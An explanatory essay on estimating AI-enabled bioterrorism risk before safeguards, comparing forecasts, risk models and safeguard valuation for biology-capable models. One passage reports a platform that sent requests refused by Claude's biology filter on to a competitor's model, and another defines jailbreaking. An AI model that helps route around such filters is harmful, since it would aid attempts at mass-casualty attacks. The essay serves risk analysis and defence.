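# Whether pre-mitigation estimates of AI-enabled bioterrorism risk should guide safeguards for biology-capable models

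## What a pre-mitigation estimate is and what it is meant to decide

A pre-mitigation estimate is an estimate of the harm an AI model might cause if its developer added no further safeguards. Analysts make these estimates for biology-capable models, meaning those that can substantially help with biological work. They focus on bioterrorism, above all an attack that starts an epidemic.

Suppose a company tests a new model before release and finds that people with no laboratory training do noticeably better at virology tasks with the model than with an internet search. The company could retrain the model on data without the hazardous material, add a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or let only vetted scientists use the full version. Each option costs money and gets in the way of some honest researchers. The test result gives the company little help in deciding which of them, if any, to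 adopt.

### From a test score to a decision

The company has run a capability evaluation, which tests what a model, or a person using it, can do. If the test compares people who have the model with similar people who do not, analysts call the improvement "uplift". Estimating deaths from a score or an uplift figure takes a good deal of extra work.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, describes risk estimation as the step between evaluating models and making decisions. Righetti gives the example of a study finding that a model enables 10% more science graduates to synthesise a virus. To estimate how much more likely this makes a major epidemic, an analyst also needs to know how many such graduates there are, how many would want to cause an epidemic, how many the authorities would stop, and how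 far the virus would spread if somebody released it. Using assumptions for all of these, Righetti estimates about 14,000 expected deaths a year in one scenario of future AI help, compared with 2,000 without it.

High test scores can mislead. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review evidence that includes the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about laboratory problems. The leading model answered 43.8% correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities. Chan and colleagues caution that such a result does not establish that anyone could complete an experiment from start to finish. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) point out that even an attacker with a competent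 plan would need equipment, time and tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people acquire through practice.

Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, carries out a deliberately simple conversion from scores to deaths. The scores came from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people wrote answers to five tasks, roughly one for each stage of a biological attack. Half of them had a chatbot and the internet, and half had the internet alone. Experts marked the answers for accuracy on a scale of 0 to 10. Walsh treated the marks as chances of success, drew from them at random 10,000 times, multiplied the five stages together and set the toll of a successful attack at 100,000 deaths. This gave 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it. (Expected deaths are the deaths that each possible outcome would cause, weighted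 by its probability and added up, so a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths counts as 1,000.)

The experiment itself had found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Much of the gap comes from multiplication, since an improvement of about 28% at each of five stages more than triples the product. Walsh presents the exercise as theoretical, and the 1,200 extra deaths are not a forecast, because a mark of 5 out of 10 for a written answer is not a 50% chance of success in a laboratory. The calculation also leaves out how many people try, so its result is deaths per attempt, and converting that to deaths per year requires a judgement about terrorists' intentions.

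Still, Walsh has a good reason for wanting a number. One can fairly easily argue that a chatbot makes some step of an attack easier, but a risk manager who knows only that cannot judge whether the added risk is large enough to matter or whether the technology's benefits outweigh it.

### Baseline, pre-mitigation, residual and marginal risk

Four terms recur in this debate, and people who use them loosely end up comparing different things. An example with invented numbers helps distinguish them.

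Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody deliberately starts an epidemic that kills a million people. The baseline risk, which is the risk without the AI capability in question, is then 100 expected deaths a year. A company builds a model that helps novices with virology. Releasing it with no added safeguards would raise the yearly chance to 5 in 10,000, so the pre-mitigation risk is 500 expected deaths a year. The company then adds a filter that prevents three-quarters of the 400 expected deaths the model would have added. The residual risk, which is the risk with safeguards in place, is 200 expected deaths a year, including the baseline 100.

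Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds beyond what the internet and other available models already allow. Pannu and colleagues urge evaluators to make a similar comparison, between a model and existing tools such as search engines. If the company's model is the only one of its kind, its marginal risk is the full 400. But a rival may already have released an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, so the rival cannot enforce safeguards afterwards. If that model has already raised the risk to 300, the company's model adds 200, and the same filter has less risk to reduce.

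| Expected deaths a year (invented) | No comparable model exists | A rival's open-weight model is already out |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 100 | 100 |
| Risk just before the company's release | 100 | 300 |
| Pre-mitigation risk | 500 | 500 |
| Marginal risk of the company's model | 400 | 200 |
| Residual risk with the filter | 200 | 350 |
| Deaths the filter prevents | 300 | 150 |

The pre-mitigation figure is 500 in both columns, yet the filter does half as much good in the second.

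What the company wants to know is whether the filter is worth having. The basic relation is:

value of a safeguard = (pre-mitigation risk − residual risk) − cost

All the terms have to be in the same unit. If the company counts each death as a loss of $10 million (another invented figure), the filter prevents $3 billion of harm a year in the first column and $1.5 billion in the second. If the filter costs $2 billion a year, mostly because it holds up legitimate medical research, the company should use it in the first case but not in the second. The cost is no easier to estimate than the risk, since it consists largely of benefits that people would otherwise have had from the model, and Walsh considers those benefits similarly complex to measure.

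A pre-mitigation estimate supplies one of the three terms. Together with the risk just before release it also sets a ceiling. In the first column no safeguard on the model can prevent more than the 400 deaths that the model adds, so the company can reject anything that costs more than $4 billion a year without asking how well it works. Below the ceiling the company does have to ask, and the total of 500 contains no information about that. (Better screening of DNA orders falls outside this ceiling. It also stops attackers who never used the model, and so it can push the risk below the baseline.)

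### Which defences stay in the estimate

Righetti uses "pre-mitigation" to mean the risk "before any additional safety mitigations are implemented", with society's existing defences still in place. Police still investigate, and companies that make DNA to order still screen their customers' requests. Righetti's model has a separate factor for people who could manage the laboratory work but would fail in the real world, in part because such defences would catch or stop them. The 500 deaths in the invented example are likewise deaths that occur despite existing defences.

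Ordinary risk management has an older pair of terms for the same comparison. Slabotsky, in *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds*, gives the standard definitions: inherent risk is the risk in the absence of controls, and residual risk is what remains once the analyst has accounted for them. The State of Tennessee's *Inherent and Residual Risk* offers the image of water flowing through a filter, with the inherent risk above and a smaller pool of residual risk below. Managers mostly use the inherent figure to decide which risks to assess first and to derive the residual figure, according to the FAIR Institute's *Take Another Look at Inherent Risk*. (FAIR stands for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a standard method for putting numbers on risk.)

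Hardly anyone specifies which controls they have assumed to be absent. Slabotsky describes clients who believed they had measured risk with no controls but had left out only some of them. A true no-controls estimate would have to assume no background checks on staff and no lock on any door, and almost every risk would then come out high. In the FAIR Institute's *A Solution for Measuring Inherent Risk*, Jack Jones, who created the FAIR standard, discusses the deeper objection that no real organisation has ever operated without controls. Any measurement of that state is therefore unreliable, as is any residual risk derived from it.

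One remedy is to estimate the risk under existing controls and then ask what further controls would achieve. Another, described in the FAIR Institute's *Using the FAIR Model to Measure Inherent Risk*, is to start from the current risk, remove a few named controls and rerun the analysis. Righetti's definition amounts to the first remedy with a new AI capability added. It avoids the worst of the problem because nobody has to imagine a society without police, but some difficulty remains because it is not always obvious which of the developer's safeguards count as additional.

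### OpenAI's scores before and after mitigation

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made a before-and-after comparison part of the company's release rules. It introduced a scorecard that graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, one of which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI committed to running the same evaluations on versions of each model without safeguards (pre-mitigation) and with them (post-mitigation). The pre-mitigation versions included some that OpenAI had trained further for the particular misuse, to test the worst case it knew of.

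OpenAI used the pre-mitigation grade to set its level of security and to drive work on mitigations. It used the post-mitigation grade to decide on release, deploying only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. One way a model could score "high" in the biological area was by giving anyone with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully better help towards creating a threat.

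A grade of this kind is very different from Righetti's estimate, although both are called pre-mitigation risk. OpenAI was grading what a model could do for a user. It did not multiply that by the number of people who might attempt an attack, or estimate a death toll. It can also be unclear which safeguards count as "additional". OpenAI's framework listed refusals (training a model to turn down dangerous requests) both among the safety processes the company already had and among the mitigations it might apply. An analyst could defensibly treat refusals as either, with quite different results, so a published estimate is of limited use unless its author lists the safeguards they assumed were absent.

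OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company has since replaced the scorecard with separate reports on capabilities and on safeguards, which an internal advisory group uses to assess residual risk.

### The models and the safeguards

Biology-capable models include two kinds of system. General language models work mainly in text. They can gather scientific information, help plan experiments and suggest why they failed, and the usual worry is that they will give more people skills that experts already have. Biological design tools are trained on biological data and predict or generate proteins, genomes or similar outputs. The worry with these is more that a skilled user could make something new. The two kinds overlap, because people can now operate some design tools through a chatbot, as Pannu and colleagues note.

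The safeguards on offer act at different points:

- Data filtering keeps hazardous material out of the training data.
- Unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model that has already absorbed it.
- Refusals and classifiers (programs that check requests and outputs) block dangerous uses as they happen.
- Structured access reserves some or all of a model's abilities for users whom the developer has vetted.
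- Security measures make it harder for thieves to copy the model and run it without its safeguards.
- DNA synthesis screening, which is mostly the job of DNA suppliers, checks orders for dangerous sequences before a digital design becomes physical material.

The safeguards a developer can use depend on the model. Nobody can vet the users of an open-weight model once they have downloaded it, and many biological design tools are open. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading tools, which found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. They also argue that techniques for making general language models behave safely transfer poorly to biological ones.

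Analysts disagree about how the company with the virology result should choose from this list. Some would have it make a pre-mitigation estimate and pay for the safeguards that prevent enough harm to justify their cost. Others accept that logic but think the estimates are far too unreliable to base the decision on. Still others would set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards, and then judge whether the risk left after those safeguards is acceptable, without estimating deaths.

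This disagreement is partly about values, but much of it comes from two disputes of fact. Analysts differ over whether the existing estimates overstate or understate the danger AI adds, and over whether a developer can use even a roughly accurate estimate of the total to choose a safeguard.

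## The case for letting pre-mitigation estimates guide safeguards

Analysts who want to use pre-mitigation estimates to choose between safeguards argue first that nobody can work out a safeguard's value from an estimate that already assumes the safeguard works.

The invented company with the $2 billion filter shows how the mistake happens. The filter cuts the risk from 500 expected deaths a year to 200, and 100 of those would occur even without the model. Suppose a new manager asks an analyst how dangerous the model is with the filter running. The analyst correctly answers that it adds 100 expected deaths a year. At $10 million each, that is $1 billion of harm, half of what the company pays for the filter, so the manager switches it off. The risk goes back up to 500 expected deaths a year. The analyst's figure left out the $3 billion of harm a year that the filter was preventing.

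The historical record can mislead in the same way. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. But that bound applies to the conditions of those years, when models were weaker and some developers were already training theirs to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who wants to drop a safeguard cannot cite the quiet as a reason, since the quiet may be the safeguard's doing. (It may also mean that nobody tried, in which case the safeguard did nothing. The record fits both.)

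So someone has to estimate what would happen without the safeguard. Needing an estimate doesn't mean anyone can make a good one, and an analyst could accept this argument and still distrust the existing numbers.

### What a number adds to a test score

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management, object that AI companies' safety frameworks set limits on what models can do, which is only the source of the risk. They say the frameworks often leave out how attackers behave and how an attack would lead to harm.

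Numbers help people find out where they disagree. Two advisers may both say that a model "significantly" raises the risk when one means by a tenth and the other means tenfold. If each writes down how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed and how many would die, they can see which figures they disagree on. Numerical forecasts are also easier to test. Murray and colleagues give the example of a forecast that damage will rise tenfold. If the following years' figures show no such rise, the forecasters know they have to revise their risk model, whereas almost any outcome could fit a forecast of "significant" harm.

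Numerical estimates also help a developer match its safeguards to the size of the risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite the advice in ISO 31000, the international risk-management standard, that organisations rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and spend on mitigation in proportion to expected harm. If an estimate is broken into steps, a developer can look for the step where the model adds most to the risk and put the safeguard there, instead of choosing between doing nothing and withholding the model.

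Suppose, with invented figures again, that an attempt requires both knowledge and hands-on skill. Half of the people who try have the knowledge, and 2% of those have the skill, so one attempt in 100 succeeds. A model that supplies all the missing knowledge raises this to two in 100. A second model adds no knowledge but coaches people in the laboratory until 20% have the skill, which raises the success rate to ten in 100. A blanket restriction on help with biology would treat the two models alike. The estimate gives developers a reason to leave general biology teaching open to everyone and to focus on who can get detailed help with laboratory problems.

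Murray and colleagues argue that if one capability opens a whole route to harm, mitigation can focus on that capability. This is the main reason supporters of pre-mitigation estimates see them as a protection against excessive restriction as well as recklessness.

### The Forecasting Research Institute study

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute released what it called the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results.

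The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Each participant forecast the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. ("Human-caused" is wide enough to take in laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so this is not purely a forecast about terrorism.)

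The participants then forecast the same risk again under 13 scenarios, each supposing that AI had achieved a particular result by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In others, AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise a live virus. For the virus scenarios, the institute also asked what the risk would be if certain safeguards were in place.

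| What the experts supposed | Median forecast of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No particular AI result | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise a virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The institute's summary shows that safeguards lower the estimated risk in the virus scenario from 1.25% to 0.4%. The abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 0.4% shortly after a figure of 1.5%, so a reader could easily mistake 1.5% for the starting point.

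The safeguards were fairly drastic. The most advanced models could not be open-weight, and their developers had to protect them against jailbreaking, the use of cleverly worded requests to get past a model's refusals. Major economies also had to require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

### Turning the two forecasts into a value

An analyst can use the two forecasts to estimate the safeguards' benefit. The yearly risk is 1.25% without the safeguards and 0.4% with them, a difference of 0.85 percentage points. Each epidemic in the forecast kills at least 100,000 people, so the safeguards prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. At the hypothetical company's value of $10 million per death prevented, that benefit is worth at least $8.5 billion a year. On these figures, the safeguards are worth having if they cost less than that, including the cost of delayed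 research.

The forecasts also imply that the safeguard package would remove about nine-tenths of the AI-related risk. In this scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the experts' unconditional forecast of 0.3%, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of those points.

An analyst might reasonably distrust the second digit of these estimates. The median expert at 1.25% and the median expert at 0.4% may be different people, so the difference between the medians is only roughly the reduction in risk that a typical expert expected from the safeguards. That reduction also depends on the whole package of safeguards, which no single company can put in place, because no company can stop its rivals from releasing open-weight models or pass a law on DNA screening. Comparing individual safeguards is a separate problem.

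Even so, the subtraction provides information that observation could not. The chance of going ten years without such an epidemic is about 97% if the true yearly risk is 0.3%, and still about 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten years without one would therefore barely help distinguish the two risks, although the second is five times the first.

### How far the experts and superforecasters agreed

The superforecasters gave similar answers on the risk. In an online discussion, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive describes the two groups as "relatively aligned" on the biological and cybersecurity risks that the institute has studied. This agreement is some evidence that biosecurity specialists aren't exaggerating the danger they work on, since generalists have less reason to exaggerate it.

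It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the groups also made the same mistake. Both expected AI to take until 2030 or later to reach certain capabilities that they thought would raise the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare OpenAI's o3 model with teams of virologists, and found that it already matched a top team in April 2025. The groups differed more clearly later, when superforecasters predicted the results of a laboratory trial of AI help more accurately than the specialists did, according to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

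Supporters of pre-mitigation estimates take the o3 result to mean that 1.5% is now the experts' own estimate for the current situation rather than for a hypothetical one, which is a little hasty. A forecaster who expects AI to match the virologists only after 2030, when asked to suppose that it does so by early 2026, may well imagine faster progress in everything else too. Some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% could reflect that wider progress rather than help with virology.

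### Murray and colleagues' six steps

A survey of this kind gives the risk as one figure, and a reader cannot see which part of an attack the forecasters had in mind. Murray and colleagues set out a way to build the figure from its parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts the method among a small number of publications that have become a foundation for modelling AI-enabled risks. It has six steps:

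1. Choose the scenarios. Analysts combine types of attacker, target and method, then discard the implausible combinations. In cybersecurity, where Murray and colleagues developed the method, there were 560 to start with.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert could estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the harm from a successful attack.
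3. Estimate every quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, relying on historical cases where they exist.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, usually benchmark scores, that can serve as evidence of how much AI changes each quantity.
5. Ask experts to convert the measurements into new estimates. The experts consider about five test tasks of rising difficulty and say, for each, how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a given stage if this were the hardest task the model could reliably do.
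6. Combine the estimates by computer simulation. The computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the range that the experts gave, and the many results show how uncertain the total is.

In the fifth step, the experts answer separately, discuss their answers and then revise them. Each gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Analysts aim to be able to say, for example, that they are 90% confident that the expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion if a model scores above a certain mark. A regulator or company can then compare that estimate with a limit set in advance, as aviation authorities do when they require that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

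A developer can also represent a safeguard as a change to one or more of the quantities. Vetting users reduces the number of attackers who have access to the model, and blocking requests reduces the chance of success at the stages where those requests would have helped. The analyst can then run the calculation with and without the safeguard.

Breaking a scenario into more stages makes it easier to see where AI helps, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge a drawback. An expert who judges a whole stage at once can allow for routes that nobody has written down. When experts judge smaller pieces of that stage, their estimates leave out some routes. Different experts may also imagine different attacks, so that the combined figure doesn't correspond to any attack that could actually happen.

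Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review catches bad numbers. They sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in a field with plenty of data. The full application, which Barrett and colleagues describe in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), is also in cybersecurity. It used nine experts to estimate the effect of AI in one scenario and used language models in place of experts elsewhere.

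### Applying the method to biology

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to extend the method to biological risk. They want to use expected harm to derive minimum thresholds that all the leading AI companies could share.

Their cybersecurity section shows how a pre-mitigation estimate can set a target for safeguards. They estimate that giving the general public access to the most capable model they consider would add about $68 billion a year in expected damage. They then multiply the added damage by an "exposure" factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for open public access, less than 1 if the developer vets users, and possibly more than 1 for an open-weight model, because users can remove its protections. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of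 the public level. Anterola and colleagues stress that their inputs are illustrative and that they have not shown any real vetting scheme achieves this. But an auditor could test a scheme against that figure, and the developer would not have to choose between full release and none.

In biology they start from the same equation:

risk = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

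They work out only the first two of the six steps. In the first, they define attackers ranging from novices with basic scientific training to state programmes, and match them to the companies' existing thresholds. In the second, they divide an attack into six stages and multiply the chances of success at each stage, given success at the previous ones. AI mostly supplies information at some stages, but at others the obstacle is physical or a lack of hands-on skill. Large gains at the information stages may therefore leave the overall chance of success very low.

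An attacker can get through some stages by more than one route, and fails at such a stage only if every route fails. Two independent routes with a 10% chance of success each therefore give a 19% chance of getting through. A safeguard that closes one route lowers this to 10%, removing roughly half the chance at that stage. An analyst who had modeled only the closed route would have concluded that the safeguard reduced the chance to zero.

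Anterola and colleagues only outline the other four steps:

- *Baseline without AI.* Successful sophisticated attacks are so rare in modern times that there is no frequency to measure. Experts have to judge how a hypothetical attacker would fare.
- *Measurements of AI ability.* No existing test covers the whole chain, leaves the best models room to improve and has acceptance across the companies.
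- *The effect of AI.* Models already do about as well as the tests can measure on planning questions. They are still improving on laboratory troubleshooting, where the best score is about 52%. Measured help across the whole chain remains low and does not rise steadily from one model to the next.
- *The total.* They assign no values to the number of attempts or the harm per success, so they calculate no expected deaths. They describe what a future threshold might look like, such as a doubling of the chance of success concentrated at the physical and hands-on stages.

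Anterola and colleagues call this a diagnosis rather than a failure, because it identifies what researchers need to measure next. That is fair, but a company that has to choose a safeguard this year will find it less useful than supporters of the method would like. The company learns that help with hands-on work deserves more attention than help with planning, but not how much to spend.

### The MIT and Queensland survey

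Saeri and colleagues at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech asked a much larger group a with-and-without question. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, using a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers.

The experts judged how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, under two scenarios. In the first, "business as usual", organisations and governments keep up their existing practices but add no AI-specific mitigations, which is close to Righetti's pre-mitigation condition. In the second, organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against the risks.

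The average probability fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, a category that includes AI systems able to assist with weapons development. Expected severity fell for all 24 risks. Neither category isolates biology, and the first also includes hacking and autonomous weapons. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as frequencies checked against events.

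These experts expected mitigation to remove a little under half of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected their package of safeguards to remove about two-thirds of the total risk in the virus scenario, and nearly all of the risk added by AI. The surveys differed in the dangers they covered and in who responded, but also in the safeguards respondents had in mind.

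### Do respondents picture the same safeguards?

Estimating the effect of safeguards by subtracting one risk estimate from another can mislead if experts assume different baselines. Suppose two experts agree completely about how the world works. Asked for the risk without new safeguards, one imagines models that answer every question and says 1.5%. The other assumes companies will keep training models to refuse and says 0.8%. Both say 0.4% for the world with new safeguards. The first seems to think the safeguards reduce the risk by 1.1 percentage points and the second by 0.4, entirely because they assumed different baselines.

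Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that in their own survey "different experts may have imagined different policy packages". They deliberately kept the policy description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning was unclear even to experts. As a result, their nine-point fall mostly reflects how much experts expect from sensible policy in general, and a developer could not use it to estimate how much a filter would help.

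The objection is weaker against the Forecasting Research Institute's study, which specified the measures experts should assume, but it still applies to the forecast without those measures. If some experts who said 1.25% were already counting on companies to resist jailbreaking, the drop to 0.4% understates how much the safeguards reduce the risk compared with having none. The drop also overstates what a real screening law would achieve if some experts assumed that every DNA supplier would obey it perfectly. We can't tell from the two medians which error is larger.

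Asking the same people both questions removes one kind of distortion. An expert who doubles every probability would say 2.5% and 0.8% where a colleague says 1.25% and 0.4%. The first expert's estimate of deaths prevented is twice as high, but both think the safeguards remove 68% of the risk. Differences in what respondents imagine do not cancel in this way and call for more careful wording. The first question could list the safeguards to treat as absent, and the second could state how often each one fails. With Murray and colleagues' method, an analyst could ask only how a named safeguard changes the chance of success at one stage.

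## The case against relying on these estimates

Sceptics doubt that respondents have anything to base their answers on, however carefully the questions are worded. Attacks are so rare that experience can't correct a bad forecast. Attackers change their plans when defenders act, and nobody has measured how many people would try to start an epidemic. Sceptics can still think the danger is serious, but they argue that an estimate of expected deaths is too weak to justify a costly decision.

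### Can experience correct a bad forecast?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to somebody who doubts it. They are writing about human extinction caused by AI, and they object only to using such forecasts in public policy, accepting that companies may find them helpful. Much of their reasoning still applies to bioterrorism.

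A forecaster can base an estimate on a record of similar events, as a car insurer does with past accidents, or on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they work out the chance of a large asteroid strike from the frequency of small ones. Without either, the forecaster has only personal judgement. Judgements about the risk of human extinction from AI differ enormously. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

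Narayanan and Kapoor show why track records, the usual basis for trusting a forecaster, fail for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster gives a one-in-a-million disaster a 1% chance, which is 10,000 times too high. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

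Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, the hundred million would fall, by a rough calculation, to about 100,000, which is still far more forecasts of rare disasters than anyone will ever score.

The estimates are also more likely to be too high than too low. Under the first of those rules, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who overestimates a remote risk receives almost no penalty. Forecasters who are unsure therefore have a reason to guess high.

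According to Righetti's summary, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, argued that checking predictions of bioterrorism against the past yields little information because such events are so rare. Righetti puts the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% now and 1.05% in a future scenario where AI helps the attacker. An epidemic within ten years would be evidence for the higher figure, since it is almost seven times as likely at that rate. But the estimate is meant to help people act before an epidemic happens.

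Defenders can fairly reply that bioterrorism risk is much easier to estimate than extinction risk. Bioterrorism has some precedents, though few, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat the lack of comparable events as a matter of degree. An analyst can also split the estimate into parts and check some of them separately. National statistics show how many people have biology degrees, natural pandemics give an idea of the death toll, and laboratory trials can test how much AI helps a novice.

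This reply defends parts of the estimate better than it defends the total. The total is a product, so good data on one factor can't make up for a guess at another. Righetti rates the available evidence as low for three of the factors that the model multiplies together: success in the laboratory, willingness to attack, and the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic.

### Attackers who adapt

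Engineers developed quantitative risk assessment for machines, whose failures are not deliberate. Terrorists choose how to attack, so if one route is blocked, they may well look for another.

Experts have argued for years about whether the method suits terrorism at all. The works Righetti cites on this include the US National Research Council's 2008 call to change the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment and a 2011 paper by Brown and Cox on how probabilistic risk assessment can mislead terrorism risk analysis.

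Treating attackers' choices as fixed probabilities can overstate how much a safeguard reduces risk. Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack, eight by one route and two by another, and one attempt in 100 succeeds on either route. A safeguard then closes the first route completely. An analyst who holds the attackers' choices fixed will report that the risk has fallen by 80%. But if all eight switch to the second route, the risk hasn't fallen at all, and if four switch and four give up, it has fallen by 40%. The share of attackers who choose a route depends on whether that route is open, so it can't be treated as a constant like the failure rate of a valve.

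Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a similar case on its own service in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). In May 2026, its biological safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and escape immunity. The company traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer its models. The platform's developer had set it up to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

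An analyst who credited the filter with preventing everything it blocked would have overrated it. But switching can cost the user something too. In another case, Anthropic's filters left a researcher who was studying how a bird virus adapts to mammals with only the company's weakest models. The company judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help and far less than a stronger model would have given. (It was assessing its own safeguards, so a little caution is in order.)

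Analysts can answer the objection by including switching in the model. In the invented example, they could report a reduction of between zero and 80% and state which assumption about switching produces each figure. They should also consider what attackers switch to. Someone who gives up on a virus and builds a bomb still kills people, but a bomb doesn't start an epidemic, so the safeguard still achieves most of the intended reduction in expected deaths.

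Righetti draws on the older literature to recommend keeping the model simple enough for readers to see its assumptions, discussing the threat in words alongside the figures, and consulting experts with a representative range of views. This is sensible advice that makes a bad assumption about attackers easier to spot, but it does not supply a better one.

### How many people would try?

Willingness is the hardest factor to estimate. It is the share of capable people who would, in a given year, spend at least a month trying to turn a virus into a weapon. No record of this share exists, so Righetti looks at several substitutes.

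The most direct evidence of how often people might attempt such an attack comes from past weapons cases. One database lists 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half of those people seem to have had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Rose Hadshar, who compiled a separate set of cases for the study, judged that about two STEM graduates might have chosen an epidemic agent had they been able to. Righetti divides those two cases by 200 million person-years (one person-year is one person observed for one year) and gets 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Any unrecorded cases would raise the rate, while the fact that few people want to engineer a virus would lower it. Righetti assumes that the two roughly cancel.

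A second approach compares epidemic terrorism with other rare violence, such as mass shootings, suicides by airline pilots and attempts to assassinate US presidents. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than any of these, but also suspects that the records miss many attempts. These two guesses in effect cancel out, leaving the assumption that epidemic terrorism is about as common as the publicly listed attempts on presidents, which occur at a rate of 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million.

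The rate depends as much on the choice of population as on the count of attempts. Elsewhere, Righetti counts 32 plots against presidents since the Second World War. If these are the same 32, dividing them by the whole US population over that period, nearly 20 billion person-years, gives a rate about fifty times lower.

Righetti gets a third figure by estimating how many people hold beliefs that might lead them to want an epidemic and multiplying that number by the share of extremists in other areas who act violently. The last figure comes from a survey of biosecurity experts and superforecasters.

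| Basis of the estimate | Attempts per million people a year | Righetti's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Past weapons cases | about 0.01 | errors roughly cancel |
| Attempts to assassinate US presidents | about 0.1 | errors roughly cancel |
| Extremist beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | too low, as it covers only three ideologies |
| Survey, for science and engineering graduates | 0.01 to 100 | too high |
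| Survey, for people with laboratory-biology doctorates | 1 to 100 | too high |

The highest figure in the table is five million times the lowest. Righetti suspects that some survey respondents misread the question, and gives more weight to the comparisons with past violence. Righetti's final estimates are 0.3 per million for people with laboratory-biology doctorates, 0.03 for science and engineering graduates, and 0.01 for everyone else. For each of the first two groups, the top of the 90% credible interval (the range that Righetti is 90% sure contains the true rate) is 100 times the bottom.

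Righetti acknowledges weaknesses in these rates. Public records suggest about one incident involving the poison ricin in the United States every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Terrorism also comes in waves, so an average taken before a rise is a poor guide to what follows. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, went from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

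In the AI scenario, Righetti also doubles the rate of attempts for everyone without a laboratory-biology doctorate, on the grounds that more people will try if they know AI makes success more likely. It is reasonable to allow for attackers who respond to opportunities, but the factor of two is an assumption. Removing it lowers the yearly chance of an epidemic from about 1.1% to about 0.7%, by a rough calculation from the rounded inputs in Righetti's report.

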